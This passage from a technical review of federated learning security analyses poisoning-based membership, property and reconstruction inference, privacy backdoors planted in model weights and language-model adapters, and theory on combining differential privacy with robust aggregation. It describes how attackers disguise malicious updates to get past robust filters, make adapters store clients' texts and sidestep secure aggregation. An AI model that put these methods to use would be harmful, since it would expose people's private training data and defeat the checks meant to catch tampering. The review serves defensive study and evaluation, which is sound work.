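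In a second test, relevant to organisations that train together under encryption, one of two parties supplied half of the training data and gave all its examples the same label. The share of the other party's records it could identify rose from 9% to 16% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Secure aggregation wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker follows the protocol and gets the information from the result.

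### Hiding the poison among honest updates

A federated client can poison every round and watch how the global model responds. The gradient ascent attack described earlier, which raises the model's loss on a chosen record, does this. However, the attacker's update may look unusual, so a robust aggregation rule could remove it.

AgrEvader, a 2023 attack by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, mixes the gradients of mislabelled target records with gradients of ordinary ones to keep the update close to honest updates. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, make the mixture more selective. Their attacker sends

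$$g_{\text{malicious}} = \alpha\, g_{\text{attack}} + g_{\text{mask}}$$

where $g_{\text{attack}}$ comes from mislabelled targets and $g_{\text{mask}}$ from correctly labelled records that serve as camouflage. The attacker chooses the camouflage and the factor $\alpha$ to push the update as far from the honest ones as it can, but never further than the two most different honest updates are from each other. If honest updates are up to 40 degrees apart, the malicious one stays within 40 degrees of each of them. A filter that discards the most unusual update may then discard an honest client's, which is the scapegoat of the title.

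The table shows the percentage of membership judgments each attack got right on hospital discharge records (Texas100). One of ten clients was malicious, and all clients had similar data. The passive attacker only reads the global model. Angular trimmed mean, Mo and colleagues' own defence, removes the updates with the largest average angle to the others.

| Aggregation rule | Passive | Gradient ascent | AgrEvader | Scapegoat attack |
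|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 64 | 83 | 80 | 90 |
| Median | 58 | 82 | 76 | 91 |
| Trimmed mean | 63 | 81 | 76 | 88 |
| Multi-Krum | 61 | 86 | 84 | 89 |
| DeepSight | 73 | 83 | 81 | 84 |
| Angular trimmed mean | 60 | 77 | 74 | 80 |

None of the aggregation rules reduced the active attacks' accuracy to near that of random guessing. DeepSight lowered the scapegoat attack's accuracy by six percentage points but raised that of passive inference by nine, possibly because it removed honest updates and so gave the remaining clients more weight in the average. Robust rules did better on CIFAR-10, where the median lowered the scapegoat attack's accuracy from 91% to 75% and the angular trimmed mean to 71%.

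These scores overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because each comes from the attack's best round and a real attacker wouldn't know which round that was. If an attacker guessed at random on 300 target records in each of several hundred independent rounds, the best round would score about 58%. The passive results under the median are therefore no evidence of leakage, but scores of 80% or 90% are too high to be due to chance.

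The attacker in the table also sees every honest update before choosing how to disguise its own. Someone with that much access could run membership inference on each client's update and would have little need to poison anything. Results for attackers who see only their own updates are more relevant. With ten malicious clients among 50, the scapegoat attack was still 84% accurate under plain averaging, 83% under the median and 76% under the angular trimmed mean.

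Mo and colleagues also list DP among the defences, and the scapegoat attack reached 89% against it on the hospital records. However, they describe this defence only as Gaussian noise that the server adds to the gradients, and they give no clipping bound or value of $\varepsilon$. Noise gives no DP guarantee unless each client's influence is bounded, so the result doesn't show that the attack defeats DP. Client-level DP with a small $\varepsilon$ would have to stop the attack, but it would also reduce accuracy, as described earlier.

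### Poisoning to learn a proportion

Poisoning can also help property inference. In *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2022), by Mahloujifar, Ghosh and Chase, the attacker supplies part of the training data to learn how common a trait is in the rest. For example, suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records, and 30% of its smokers return within a month. The attacker adds 90 records of smokers, all marked as having returned.

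If 5% of the real patients smoke, there are 50 real smokers, of whom 15 returned. With the false records added, 105 of 140 smokers returned, or 75%, and the model predicts that a typical smoker will return. If 30% of the real patients smoke, there are 300 real smokers, of whom 90 returned. With the false records added, 180 of 390 smokers returned, or 46%, and the model predicts that a typical smoker will not return. The attacker can therefore learn which proportion is closer to the truth by querying the model once about a typical smoker.

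Mahloujifar and colleagues report that their attack was over 90% accurate when 9% to 10% of the training data was poisoned. They prove that it works whenever the training method generalises well, which makes it hard to prevent without harming the model. The tests used centralised training and don't show how well the attack would work against robust aggregation.

Record-level DP shouldn't be expected to stop this attack, because the two hospitals in the example differ by 250 smokers and the guarantee for a group that large weakens to $250\varepsilon$. Client-level DP would limit what the attacker learns about a single hospital's share of smokers, but it would still allow a good estimate of the share across many hospitals.

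### Poisoning to reconstruct other clients' data

*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a client that tries to reconstruct other clients' images. The client compares the global models from two consecutive rounds to obtain the average update, then searches for images that would have produced it. A pretrained autoencoder, a network that turns short codes into images, restricts the search to plausible images. The client also poisons training to slow it down, because gradients leak the most information in early rounds.

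One of the poisoning methods uses an ordinary backdoor as a tool for a privacy attack. Another reverses the sign of the attacker's update. In a test with ten clients and handwritten digits (MNIST), the backdoor lowered the model's final accuracy from 81% to 57% and the reversed updates lowered it to 48%, drops that operators would notice.

Robust aggregation sometimes helped the attacker. When the malicious client observed training without poisoning it, reconstruction errors were lower under Krum, the median, FreqFed and DnC than under plain averaging. A filter leaves fewer clients in the average, so fewer people's images mix together, and it can also slow training. When a filter removed the poison effectively, it could instead make reconstruction harder. On pictures of clothing, for example, the median did so against an attacker who reversed its updates.

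It is less clear how much private data the attacker recovered. After ten rounds with one common way of setting the initial weights, the average error per pixel on MNIST was 0.291 for the passive client and 0.278 for the one with a backdoor. Changing only the initial weights lowered the passive client's error to 0.277. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, always guessing the average MNIST digit gives an error of about 0.26. An error of 0.28 is therefore not good evidence that the attacker recovered particular images, even if its pictures look like digits, because the autoencoder could account for much of that resemblance.

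The same problem affects the study's most surprising finding, that local DP can make reconstruction easier. Over the first 20 rounds, adding more noise by lowering $\varepsilon$ from 3.3 to 1.2 reduced the reconstruction error. Yue and colleagues explain this with a theorem in which noise obscures the gradients but also slows training. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and a change in the limit doesn't prove that the error itself changes.

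The finding may be consistent with the DP guarantee. At $\varepsilon = 1.2$, including a given image in the data makes any reconstruction at most about 3.3 times as likely, apart from $\delta$. The attacker can still produce a typical digit, which may resemble a private image without revealing anything specific to it. A better test would check whether the reconstructions are closer to clients' real images than to similar images not used in training.

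### Model weights that store their training data

A privacy backdoor is a tampered model component that makes later training leak the data it uses. Two 2024 papers share the title *Privacy Backdoors*. In one, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues tamper with a pretrained model so that anyone who trains it further on their own data exposes more about which records they used. In the other, Feng and Tramèr change the weights so that further training stores copies of individual examples in the model. The victim may have downloaded the model from a public repository.

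Feng and Tramèr's attack relies on the division described at the start of the report, which recovers a record from the changes to a neuron that only that record activated. Ordinary training soon overwrites these changes, so they design neurons that switch off after one record activates them, which preserves the stored values until training ends.

Privacy backdoors have little in common with ordinary backdoors beyond the tampering itself.

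| | Ordinary backdoor | Privacy backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Typical attacker | A malicious client | The server, or the supplier of the starting model |
| Victims | People who rely on the model's predictions | People whose records a client trains on |
| What activates it | A trigger in an input after training | An ordinary training record |
| Purpose | Make the model give a chosen output | Copy or identify private data |
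| How long it must last | Until someone uses the finished model | Until the attacker sees the update or the trained model |

Backdoor filters don't protect against these attacks, because the server that would run them may be the attacker. Clients have to inspect what they receive or limit what their updates reveal.

*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to federated language models, where clients usually train only a small added component called an adapter. In the NeuroImprint attack, a malicious server supplies an adapter with 2,000 neurons that each respond to a narrow range of inputs. Ideally, every training text activates exactly one neuron once. The server then divides the changes as above and translates the result back into words.

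Developers usually train language models with the Adam optimiser or its variant AdamW, which mix each gradient with earlier ones. A neuron that receives only one gradient avoids most of this mixing, but the optimiser also rescales the step, so roughly only the sign of each value remains. An attacker can often still guess the words from these signs. The recovered texts' average similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, was at least 0.95 in nearly every test with plain gradient descent, but ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 with AdamW.

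Across four models and four data sets, the server recovered between 53% and 80% of the victim's 800 texts. Simple probability accounts for most of this. If 800 texts fall at random into 2,000 equally likely ranges, the chance that a text has a range to itself is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{799} \approx 67\%$$

The attack therefore works better with more neurons and worse with more texts. The server also needs public texts similar to the private ones to set the ranges. When it used general questions and answers to prepare for a medical data set, the recovery rate fell to 25% with plain gradient descent.

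The attack gets around secure aggregation by sending the working adapter only to the victim. Other clients receive a version whose neurons almost never activate, so they add almost nothing to the victim's contribution in the sum. Clients would detect this if they compared fingerprints of the models they received, as Bell and colleagues suggest. If the server sent everyone the working adapter instead, 8,000 texts from ten clients would share the same 2,000 neurons, and only about 2% of the texts would activate a neuron that no other text did. The server could add neurons to compensate, but the adapter would grow from about 200 MB to several gigabytes.

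Shi and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from the tampering. They make the adapter add the same number to every position in a vector, which the model's next step removes by subtracting the average. For example, adding 5 to (1, 2, 3) gives (6, 7, 8), and subtracting the average turns both vectors into (−1, 0, 1). But an adapter whose output has no effect on the loss receives no gradient, so it can't store anything. The cancellation must therefore be imperfect in practice, presumably because training soon changes the adapter's output weights. This explanation also doesn't fit Llama and Qwen, two of the four models, because their normalisation step doesn't subtract the average.

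In *FedCVESA* (Li, Zhang and Luo, 2026), the server controls the clients' training program and uses it to train selected weights to resemble the pixels of a private image. The server keeps those weights out of the averaging and reads the image from them after training. One colour image from CIFAR-10 needs 3,072 of the model's roughly 11 million weights. The server has to see the target clients' own values for these weights, so standard secure aggregation would block this version of the attack. However, an attacker who controls the program could probably find an easier way to take the data, and could also switch off any privacy noise.

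### Defences against privacy backdoors

NeuroImprint leaves visible traces. Many of its neurons have identical weights, their biases follow an unusual pattern, and the adapter uses a non-standard activation function. A client that accepts only approved designs and checks the weights before training could reject the adapter. Shi and colleagues expect that an attacker could disguise some of these traces, but that doing so would make the attack less effective.

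*TriShield* (Wei, 2026) builds on this check. The client resets neurons with suspiciously uniform or repeated weights, then fills the optimiser's memory with gradients from public text to make the division fail. After training, it keeps only the part of its update that lies in directions useful for public examples of the task.

In small tests on GPT-2, TriShield reduced the recovery of private words from 100% to 0% against most versions of the attack. But these versions had only eight storage neurons, placed in a compressed type of adapter that Shi and colleagues consider unsuitable for storing data. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how TriShield would perform against the original attack, which had 2,000 neurons.

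The title's claim of "zero utility loss" is also unproven. The last step kept only about 12% of the gradient. The accuracy test used 15 examples, and the defended model got one fewer right. The large-scale accuracy figures are projections. The guarantee assumes that the stored data lies entirely outside the directions the client keeps, which an attacker would try to prevent.

TriShield's comparison with local DP has a similar weakness. It reports a recovery rate of 3.2% and accuracy of 78.4% for DP at $\varepsilon = 1$, against 0% and 91.8% for TriShield. The 72.3% recovery rate without a defense, in the same table, supposedly comes from Shi and colleagues, but it is for a film-review data set that is not among their four main ones.

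DP should work against privacy backdoors if the client clips its gradients and adds the noise itself, because the guarantee holds for any starting weights, including tampered ones. In NeuroImprint, a text of 128 tokens with 64 values each takes up 8,192 weights of a neuron. If the client clips the text's gradient to length $C$, each of these weights receives on average at most about $C/90$. Noise with a multiplier of 1 has a standard deviation of $C$, which is too much for the server to read the text.

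If the server already suspects a particular text, it can still test that guess by adding up the evidence across all 8,192 weights. The combined signal is as large as $C$, and the noise along that one direction is also about $C$. After one training step, the server's judgment of whether the text was there could be correct about 69% of the time. Feng and Tramèr found that tampered models let an attacker come close to the theoretical limit of DP. They conclude that it is unsafe to train a model from an untrusted source with a loose guarantee in the hope that real attacks will be weaker than the guarantee allows.

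Central DP protects clients' data from outsiders and other clients when an honest server has unknowingly started from a tampered model, but it can't protect clients from a malicious server.

### Inference that improves a backdoor

A backdoor attacker benefits from knowing what honest clients' data look like. If a malicious client has pictures of only two of the ten classes, its update may stand out even before the client adds a trigger. *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes an attacker that first generates the missing data with a generative adversarial network, the technique that Xu and colleagues studied as a privacy attack.

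The attacker then trains on its real images, the generated ones and the backdoor images together. Its update resembles those of clients with more varied data, and the attacker can choose which classes the trigger should affect. Mei and colleagues report that this method helped existing backdoors evade defences on handwritten digits, small photographs and faces.

DP would not necessarily stop the inference step. The attacker needs typical examples of a class, and record-level DP still lets a model learn what a class looks like from many people's records. Client-level DP would help if only one client held the class, as in a face recognition system where each phone holds its owner's pictures. If many clients hold the class, an accurate global model will still help the attacker generate useful images.

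Backdoor attacks rely more on inference in vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different information about the same people. For example, a bank might hold customers' incomes, a shop their purchases, and a third party the labels, which record who defaulted on a loan. A malicious shop can alter its own features, but it can't change the labels, and it doesn't know which customers belong to the class it wants the model to predict.

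*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) solves this problem in two steps. The attacker first infers labels, then adds its trigger to training records that belong to the target class. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class even though every label is correct.

In the simplest vertical systems, the messages a party needs for training reveal the labels. Suppose the model adds the parties' scores to predict one of three classes, and assigns a customer probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the first class is correct, the party receives the gradient (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). With the usual loss function, the correct class is always the only one with a negative value. More complicated systems hide the signs, so the attacker needs another method, such as starting from a few labels it already knows.

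Encrypting the messages for individual customers doesn't fully prevent label inference or backdoors. In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021), Liu, Zou and colleagues recovered labels from gradients averaged over a batch. They also planted a backdoor by replacing encrypted messages, so an attacker doesn't always have to infer every label first.

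For DP to hide the labels, the noise has to affect the messages that the attacker receives, so adding noise only to the finished model is too late. The label holder could instead randomise the labels before training. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 1$, it would keep each true label 23% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. If all classes are equally common, even an attacker who reads every randomised label perfectly would guess the true label only 23% of the time, compared with 94% at $\varepsilon = 5$.

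Neither randomised labels nor DP more generally can stop an attacker from predicting labels from its own data. For example, if customers' purchases strongly indicate who will default, a shop can find enough likely members of the target class without reading any messages.

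## What the theory says when the server is trusted and when it is not

Whether privacy helps or hinders robustness depends first on whether clients trust the server, because clients who don't trust it add noise to their updates before it can filter them. Theorists have proved that privacy and robustness can support each other when the server is trusted, but that combining them adds extra error when the server is curious. Most of these theorems concern the model's error on honest clients' data, which a backdoor hardly changes.

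### Each property can provide the other

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, proved that a sufficiently private algorithm is automatically robust. If a private algorithm with $\delta = 0$ fails on clean data with probability $\beta$, then by the group privacy argument described earlier, it fails with probability at most $e^{k\varepsilon}\beta$ after an attacker replaces $k$ records.

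At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, for example, an algorithm that fails once in a million runs on clean data fails at most 0.015% of the time with 10 corrupted records and at most 2.2% of the time with 20. With 28, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer provides a guarantee.

The theorem therefore applies only if the algorithm is extremely reliable. For the algorithm to tolerate 1,000 corrupted records out of 100,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\beta$ must be below $e^{-500}$, or about 1 in $10^{217}$, and $\delta$ must be zero or exponentially small. With a typical $\delta$ of 0.00001, the $\delta$ terms alone could raise the failure probability to 34% after 20 corrupted records.

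The usual way to make a randomised algorithm more reliable is to run it several times and combine the answers, but here each run reuses the private data and weakens the privacy guarantee. Georgiev and Hopkins point out that the best private estimators often reach the required reliability without repetition, though some fast ones don't. One example is estimating an average vector with only $k$ nonzero entries, where $\beta$ is the allowed probability of failure. A fast method needs a number of records proportional to $k^2\ln(1/\beta)$, while a slower one needs a number proportional to $k^2 + \ln(1/\beta)$. With $k = 10$ and $\beta = e^{-500}$, these are 50,000 and 600 records, ignoring other factors.

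*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) proved the converse by turning robust estimators into private ones. The method scores each possible answer by the number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to give roughly that answer. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon \times \text{score}}$. Changing one record changes each score by at most 1, so the choice satisfies differential privacy (DP) with parameter $2\varepsilon$.

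Suppose the median age of 1,001 patients is 50, and 60 of them are between 50 and 52. Moving the median to 52 requires changing about 60 records, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the answer 52 gets a weight of $e^{-6}$, or 0.25% of the weight of the true median. An answer that requires 300 changes gets a weight of $e^{-30}$. With a more robust estimator, the weights fall faster and the private answer is more accurate.

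For the average of a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, with variance 1 in each, the number of records needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{d}{\alpha^2} + \frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon} + \frac{d \ln R}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error and $R$ a known limit on the size of the average. With $d = 100$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $R = 1{,}000$, accuracy alone takes 10,000 records. Privacy adds about 1,700 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 17,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

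Not every robust estimator is private. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Privacy has to hold for every possible data set, while robustness guarantees assume that honest data come from a well-behaved distribution. Privacy also requires stability when an ordinary record changes, not only when an outlier does. Krum, for example, keeps a single client's update, and a small change in one honest client's data can make it pick a different client's update, which changes the whole output.

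The method of Hopkins and colleagues avoids this by randomising the choice, but it needs either a limit such as $R$ or an estimator that is stable on every data set. It is also slow in general, because it has to work out how many records would need to change to produce each possible answer. They found efficient versions for averages and covariances, and say the two theorems together hint at an equivalence for well-behaved problems. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) still uses both directions. Training a neural network is a much harder problem, and neither theorem provides a practical way to do it.

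### When every client adds noise

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues studied a curious server in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*. They started from a known condition under which robust aggregation works: the spread of honest gradients, divided by the length of the true gradient, must stay below a limit. For a rule that averages the $n-f$ gradients closest together, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of attackers, the limit is

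$$\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{8}\,f}$$

With 11 clients, this is 3.5 for one attacker and 0.42 for five.

Noise in every weight increases the spread in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is now the number of weights, but doesn't lengthen the true gradient. The noise needed is inversely proportional to the batch size, so clients can compensate by increasing the batch in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, Guerraoui and colleagues estimate that each client needs a batch of over 5,000 records, but they leave out constants. With the constants included, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon$ close to 1, the condition requires about 15,000 records if one of 11 clients is an attacker and about 126,000 if five are.

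They also trained a model with only 69 weights to recognise phishing websites, with five attackers among 11 clients. A batch of 10 was enough for ordinary training. With a batch of 50, training still worked under either the noise or the attack alone, but combining them noticeably weakened the defence. With a batch of 500, training worked even with the two together.

They concluded that the combination was impractical, though not strictly impossible. But their condition is sufficient for robustness, not necessary, so an aggregation rule may still work when the condition fails. Their value of $\varepsilon$ also covers only one training step, and the total over a whole run would be larger.

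### The cost of combining privacy and robustness

Two years later, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved how much accuracy the combination must cost. Their server is honest but curious, and each honest client's messages must satisfy record-level DP. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, any algorithm then has a worst-case error of at least

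$$\varrho \;\gtrsim\; \underbrace{\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2}}_{\text{privacy cost}} + \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m^2}}_{\text{joint cost}} + \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\,G^2}_{\text{robustness cost}}$$

The error $\varrho$ is how far the model's average loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. There are $n$ clients, $f$ attackers and $d$ model weights, and each client has $m$ records. $G$ measures how much the honest clients' data differ. The average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient is at most $G^2$. The extra error from combining privacy and robustness arises only when a system needs both.

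The loss of accuracy from privacy noise is $d/f$ times the loss from the interaction between privacy and robustness, where $d$ is the number of weights and $f$ is the number of attackers. With a million weights and ten attackers, it is 100,000 times as large. If clients already accept the loss from their own noise, the interaction need not add much to it.

The total error may still be large. The joint cost looks tiny partly because the privacy cost is so large. A trusted server that held all $nm$ records could reduce the privacy cost to $d/(\varepsilon^2 n^2 m^2)$, which is 100 times smaller with 100 clients. The robustness cost is separate, and neither more records per client nor a larger $\varepsilon$ reduces it.

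The ratio also assumes the best possible aggregation rule. For the geometric median and the median of each weight, the known upper limit on the joint cost has an extra factor of $d$. With ten attackers, that limit is ten times the privacy cost instead of a hundred-thousandth of it.

### How the proof works

Allouah and colleagues derive each cost separately, using the simple task of estimating an average.

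The privacy cost is derived from a case in which all $n$ clients hold a copy of the same $m$ records and there are no attackers. Every client's messages then reveal something about the same records, so the total privacy loss grows from $\varepsilon$ to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. An earlier theorem shows that any private estimate of an average from $m$ records has an error of at least about $d/(\varepsilon^2 m^2)$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ in this bound gives the privacy cost.

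Defending against attackers adds error because the server can't distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data. Suppose two of ten clients send 1 and the other eight send 0. If the two are attackers, the honest average is 0. If they are honest and two of the others are attackers, the honest average is 2/8, or 0.25. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any estimate it makes will be off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

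The proof of the joint error term uses a case where one client holds the private records, $f$ clients hold only the value −1, and the rest hold only +1. Any $f$ clients could be the attackers, so the algorithm has to be accurate for every possible group of $n-f$ honest clients. This requires its error on the private client's average to be at most about $n/f$ times $\varrho$. The server learns about the private records only through that client's private messages, so its error on their average is at least about $1/(\varepsilon^2 m^2)$. Dividing this lower bound by $n/f$ gives the joint error term. The number of weights doesn't appear because this part of the proof uses a single dimension.

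The full theorem assumes a very small $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{4\sqrt{2n\ln(m+1)}}$$

For 100 clients with 10,000 records each, $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.006, about a thousandth of the 5 that Li and colleagues used in many of their backdoor tests. Only the proof of the privacy cost needs this limit, while the proof of the joint cost needs just $\varepsilon < 1$. Allouah and colleagues say that a different technique would remove such restrictions but give a slightly weaker bound.

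The theorem also uses a squared-error loss, requires $G \ge 1$ and a suitably small $\delta$, and applies only to algorithms that are already accurate. With ten attackers among 100 clients, $\varrho$ can be at most 0.0012. In this example, with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and a million weights, the error due to privacy is 4. Data in this part of the proof have length 1, so always answering zero would give an error of at most 1. An error of 4 therefore means that no algorithm can reach the required accuracy on the hardest data sets, though real data may be easier.

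### Algorithms that approach the limits

Allouah and colleagues also present an algorithm, SAFE-DSHB, whose error matches their lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. This result covers strongly convex losses, which curve upwards from a single minimum, but not those of ordinary neural networks. Each client computes a noisy gradient as in DP-SGD, then sends its momentum, a running average of its recent noisy gradients. Averaging smooths out some of the noise.

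For every possible group of $n-f$ clients, the server measures the variance of their messages in the direction where they vary most. It then averages the group where this variance is smallest. This handles noise better than comparing whole updates, because random noise spreads over all directions. If the noise has variance 1 in each of a million weights, its total variance is a million, but among 90 honest clients the largest variance in any one direction is about 11,000.

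Checking every group is very slow. With 100 clients and ten attackers, there are about 17 trillion groups, and the computation for each grows with the cube of the number of weights. The tests used seven clients, three of them malicious, and a 69-weight phishing detector. Accuracy was around 80% at $\varepsilon = 1.14$ and 0.32, and mostly around 75% at 0.19.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) reduces the noise without requiring a trusted server. In its CafCor algorithm, each pair of clients adds noise that cancels in the sum, like the masks in secure aggregation, and each client also adds some independent noise. But if robust aggregation discards one client's update, the matching noise stays in the other clients' updates.

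*DP-BREM* (2023) assumes a trusted server, which combines the clients' momentum and then adds noise for record-level DP. A second version, DP-BREM+, uses cryptography to generate the noise jointly, so that privacy is protected even if the server is malicious. The researchers report better accuracy than comparable methods at the same privacy level, and strong robustness to malicious clients, in tests on handwritten characters and CIFAR-10.

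DP-BREM's theory is less convincing than its tests. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) point out that DP-BREM's stated error contradicts a known lower bound. They attribute the contradiction to DP-BREM's assumption that all clients' momentum follows the same distribution. In their summary of the formula, the lasting error disappears when there are no attackers, however much privacy noise the server adds, which can't be right in general.

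The guarantee for Byz-Clip21-SGD2M does not require gradients to stay within a fixed length, a common assumption that fails even for simple squared-error losses. It also covers non-convex losses, including those of many neural networks, when the clients add the noise. However, the error from combining privacy and robustness grows with the number of weights, a problem that SAFE-DSHB avoids.

The newest bound is for client-level DP with a trusted server. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, proved that the squared length of the honest gradient at the final model, which would be zero at the best model, is at least on the order of

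$$\frac{f}{n}G^2 + \left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}$$

Combining the two goals therefore carries a penalty even when the server is trusted. The penalty is small because attackers are always a minority, which keeps the factor $1 + f/n$ below 1.5. The earlier equivalence results are consistent with this, since they don't claim there is no penalty and mostly assume that honest data come from one distribution.

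The number of records per client doesn't appear in this bound, because the guarantee protects everything a client holds. Only adding clients can reduce the error that privacy adds. With a million weights and $\varepsilon$ close to 1, the factor $d/(\varepsilon^2 n^2)$ is 2,500 for 20 hospitals and 0.04 for 5,000 phones. This is consistent with the poor accuracy that Naseri and colleagues found when they used client-level DP with few clients.

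Xiang and colleagues also present an algorithm, ByzULDP, that matches the bound for strongly convex losses, apart from a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. Before filtering, the server mixes each client's message with the previous round's noisy result. That result is already private, so reusing it causes no further privacy loss. If it makes up 99% of the mixture, a client can change the aggregate by only a hundredth as much as it could without mixing, so the server can add correspondingly less noise.

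The server then drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Filtering before adding noise can break the usual privacy proof, but Xiang and colleagues calculate how far one client can move this trimmed mean and set the noise accordingly. In tests with 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, the trimmed mean was more accurate under DP than the other robust rules and CafCor.

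The comparison with CafCor is uneven because CafCor also protects clients from the server. Xiang and colleagues' bound improves on CafCor's largest joint error term by a factor of $n$ in large models, but some of that gap may be unavoidable when the server isn't trusted. Xiang and colleagues don't establish the best possible result for client-level DP with an untrusted server.

| Algorithm | Is the server trusted with clean updates? | What DP protects | Main limitation |
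|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-DSHB | No | Single records | Far too slow for many clients or weights |
| CafCor | No | Whole clients | Clients must agree on shared noise, and aggregation is slow |
| DP-BREM | Yes | Single records | Theory assumes identically distributed momentum |
| DP-BREM+ | No | Single records | Needs cryptography to generate the noise |
| Byz-Clip21-SGD2M | No | Single records | Joint cost grows with the number of weights |
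| ByzULDP | Yes | Whole clients | Needs many clients |

### Why low error doesn't rule out a backdoor

The error bounds for federated learning all concern loss, gradients or weights on honest clients' data. An attacker who wants to ruin the model has to increase that error, but a backdoor attacker tries to avoid changing it. If the trigger is a pattern of pixels that never occurs in honest data, a backdoored model can have exactly the same honest loss as a clean one. If the trigger occurs in one honest image in 10,000 and raises the loss on that image by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.001.

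Strongly convex losses offer some protection, because a model with nearly the lowest honest loss must also have weights near the best ones. But the remaining distance may still leave room for a backdoor. If the excess loss is 0.01 and the loss has a curvature of at least 0.1, the weights can be about 0.45 away from the best ones. In a linear classifier, that could shift the score of an input with norm 10 by up to 4.5, enough to raise a predicted probability from 10% to 91%. For neural networks, the theorems usually guarantee only a small gradient on honest data, which a backdoored model can also have.

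The tests also didn't include backdoor attacks. The attacks on SAFE-DSHB and ByzULDP reversed gradients, flipped labels or shifted updates to reduce ordinary accuracy, so good results against these attacks don't show that either algorithm would stop a backdoor.

The pessimistic theorems don't settle the question either. The bound by Allouah and colleagues is on the accuracy lost on honest data when privacy and robustness are both required, not on the chance that a backdoor succeeds. The evidence that client noise can hide backdoors comes from experiments such as those by Li and colleagues.

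Georgiev and Hopkins's theorem is an exception, because its "good result" can be anything, including a model without a particular backdoor. With a trusted server and client-level DP, the theorem gives the same kind of guarantee as the certificates from Xie and colleagues, and the guarantee weakens just as fast with each extra attacker.

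## How joint tests are designed and how they compare with real deployments

Researchers disagree about whether privacy noise suppresses backdoors, partly because they make different assumptions about the server. Differences in test conditions explain much of the rest. The studies in which noise suppressed backdoors used no filter and, in most cases, few attackers, while the study in which backdoors survived used more attackers and six filters. Hardly anyone has run a privacy attack and a backdoor attack on the same system, and the best-documented deployments differ considerably from the tests.

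### Conditions in the main studies

The table compares the three main studies of differential privacy (DP) and backdoors. It leaves out a second series by Naseri and colleagues with more attackers.

| Study | Who adds noise | What DP protects | $\varepsilon$ | Attackers per round | Must attackers obey? | Filter | Privacy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseri and colleagues, local DP | Clients | Single records | 1.7 to 7.5 | 1 in 24 on digits, 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 elsewhere | Tested both ways | None | On separate models |
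| Naseri and colleagues, central DP | Server | Whole clients | 1.2 to 8 | As above | No | None | On separate models |
| Xie and colleagues, client-level | Server | Whole clients | Mostly below 1 | 1% to 5% of all clients | No | None | None |
| Xie and colleagues, record-level | Clients | Single records | Best results at 0.4 to 0.7 | 1 in 10 | Yes | None | None |
| Li and colleagues | Clients | Single records | 0.5 to 20 | Usually 6 in 30 | They obey, skip or fake the noise | Six, one at a time | None |

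One attacker among 24 clients is a much weaker threat than six among 30. Suppose $m$ of $n$ clients send the same backdoored change and every client adds independent noise of the same size. In the average, the backdoor has a weight of $m/n$, while the noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The strength of the backdoor relative to the noise is therefore proportional to

$$\frac{m/n}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{n}}$$

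This is 0.20 for one attacker in 24 and 1.10 for six in 30, so the backdoor stands out more than five times as clearly with six. Without a filter, the success rate on handwritten digits also rises, from 10% for one attacker in 24 to 41%, 82% and 97% for two, four and six in 30.

The ratio doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies, since they also used different triggers and values of $\varepsilon$. Similar ratios can also give different results on different tasks. In Naseri and colleagues' experiments, about one participant in ten was an attacker on both CIFAR-10 and Reddit, but local DP reduced the backdoor's success rate to 10% on CIFAR-10 and only to 45% on Reddit.

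The missing filters matter just as much. Li and colleagues found that noise can hide a backdoor from a filter, but neither Naseri and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues combined DP with a filter, so they could not have observed this masking. Xie and colleagues tested Krum and similar rules only as alternatives to DP. The three sets of results are therefore compatible.

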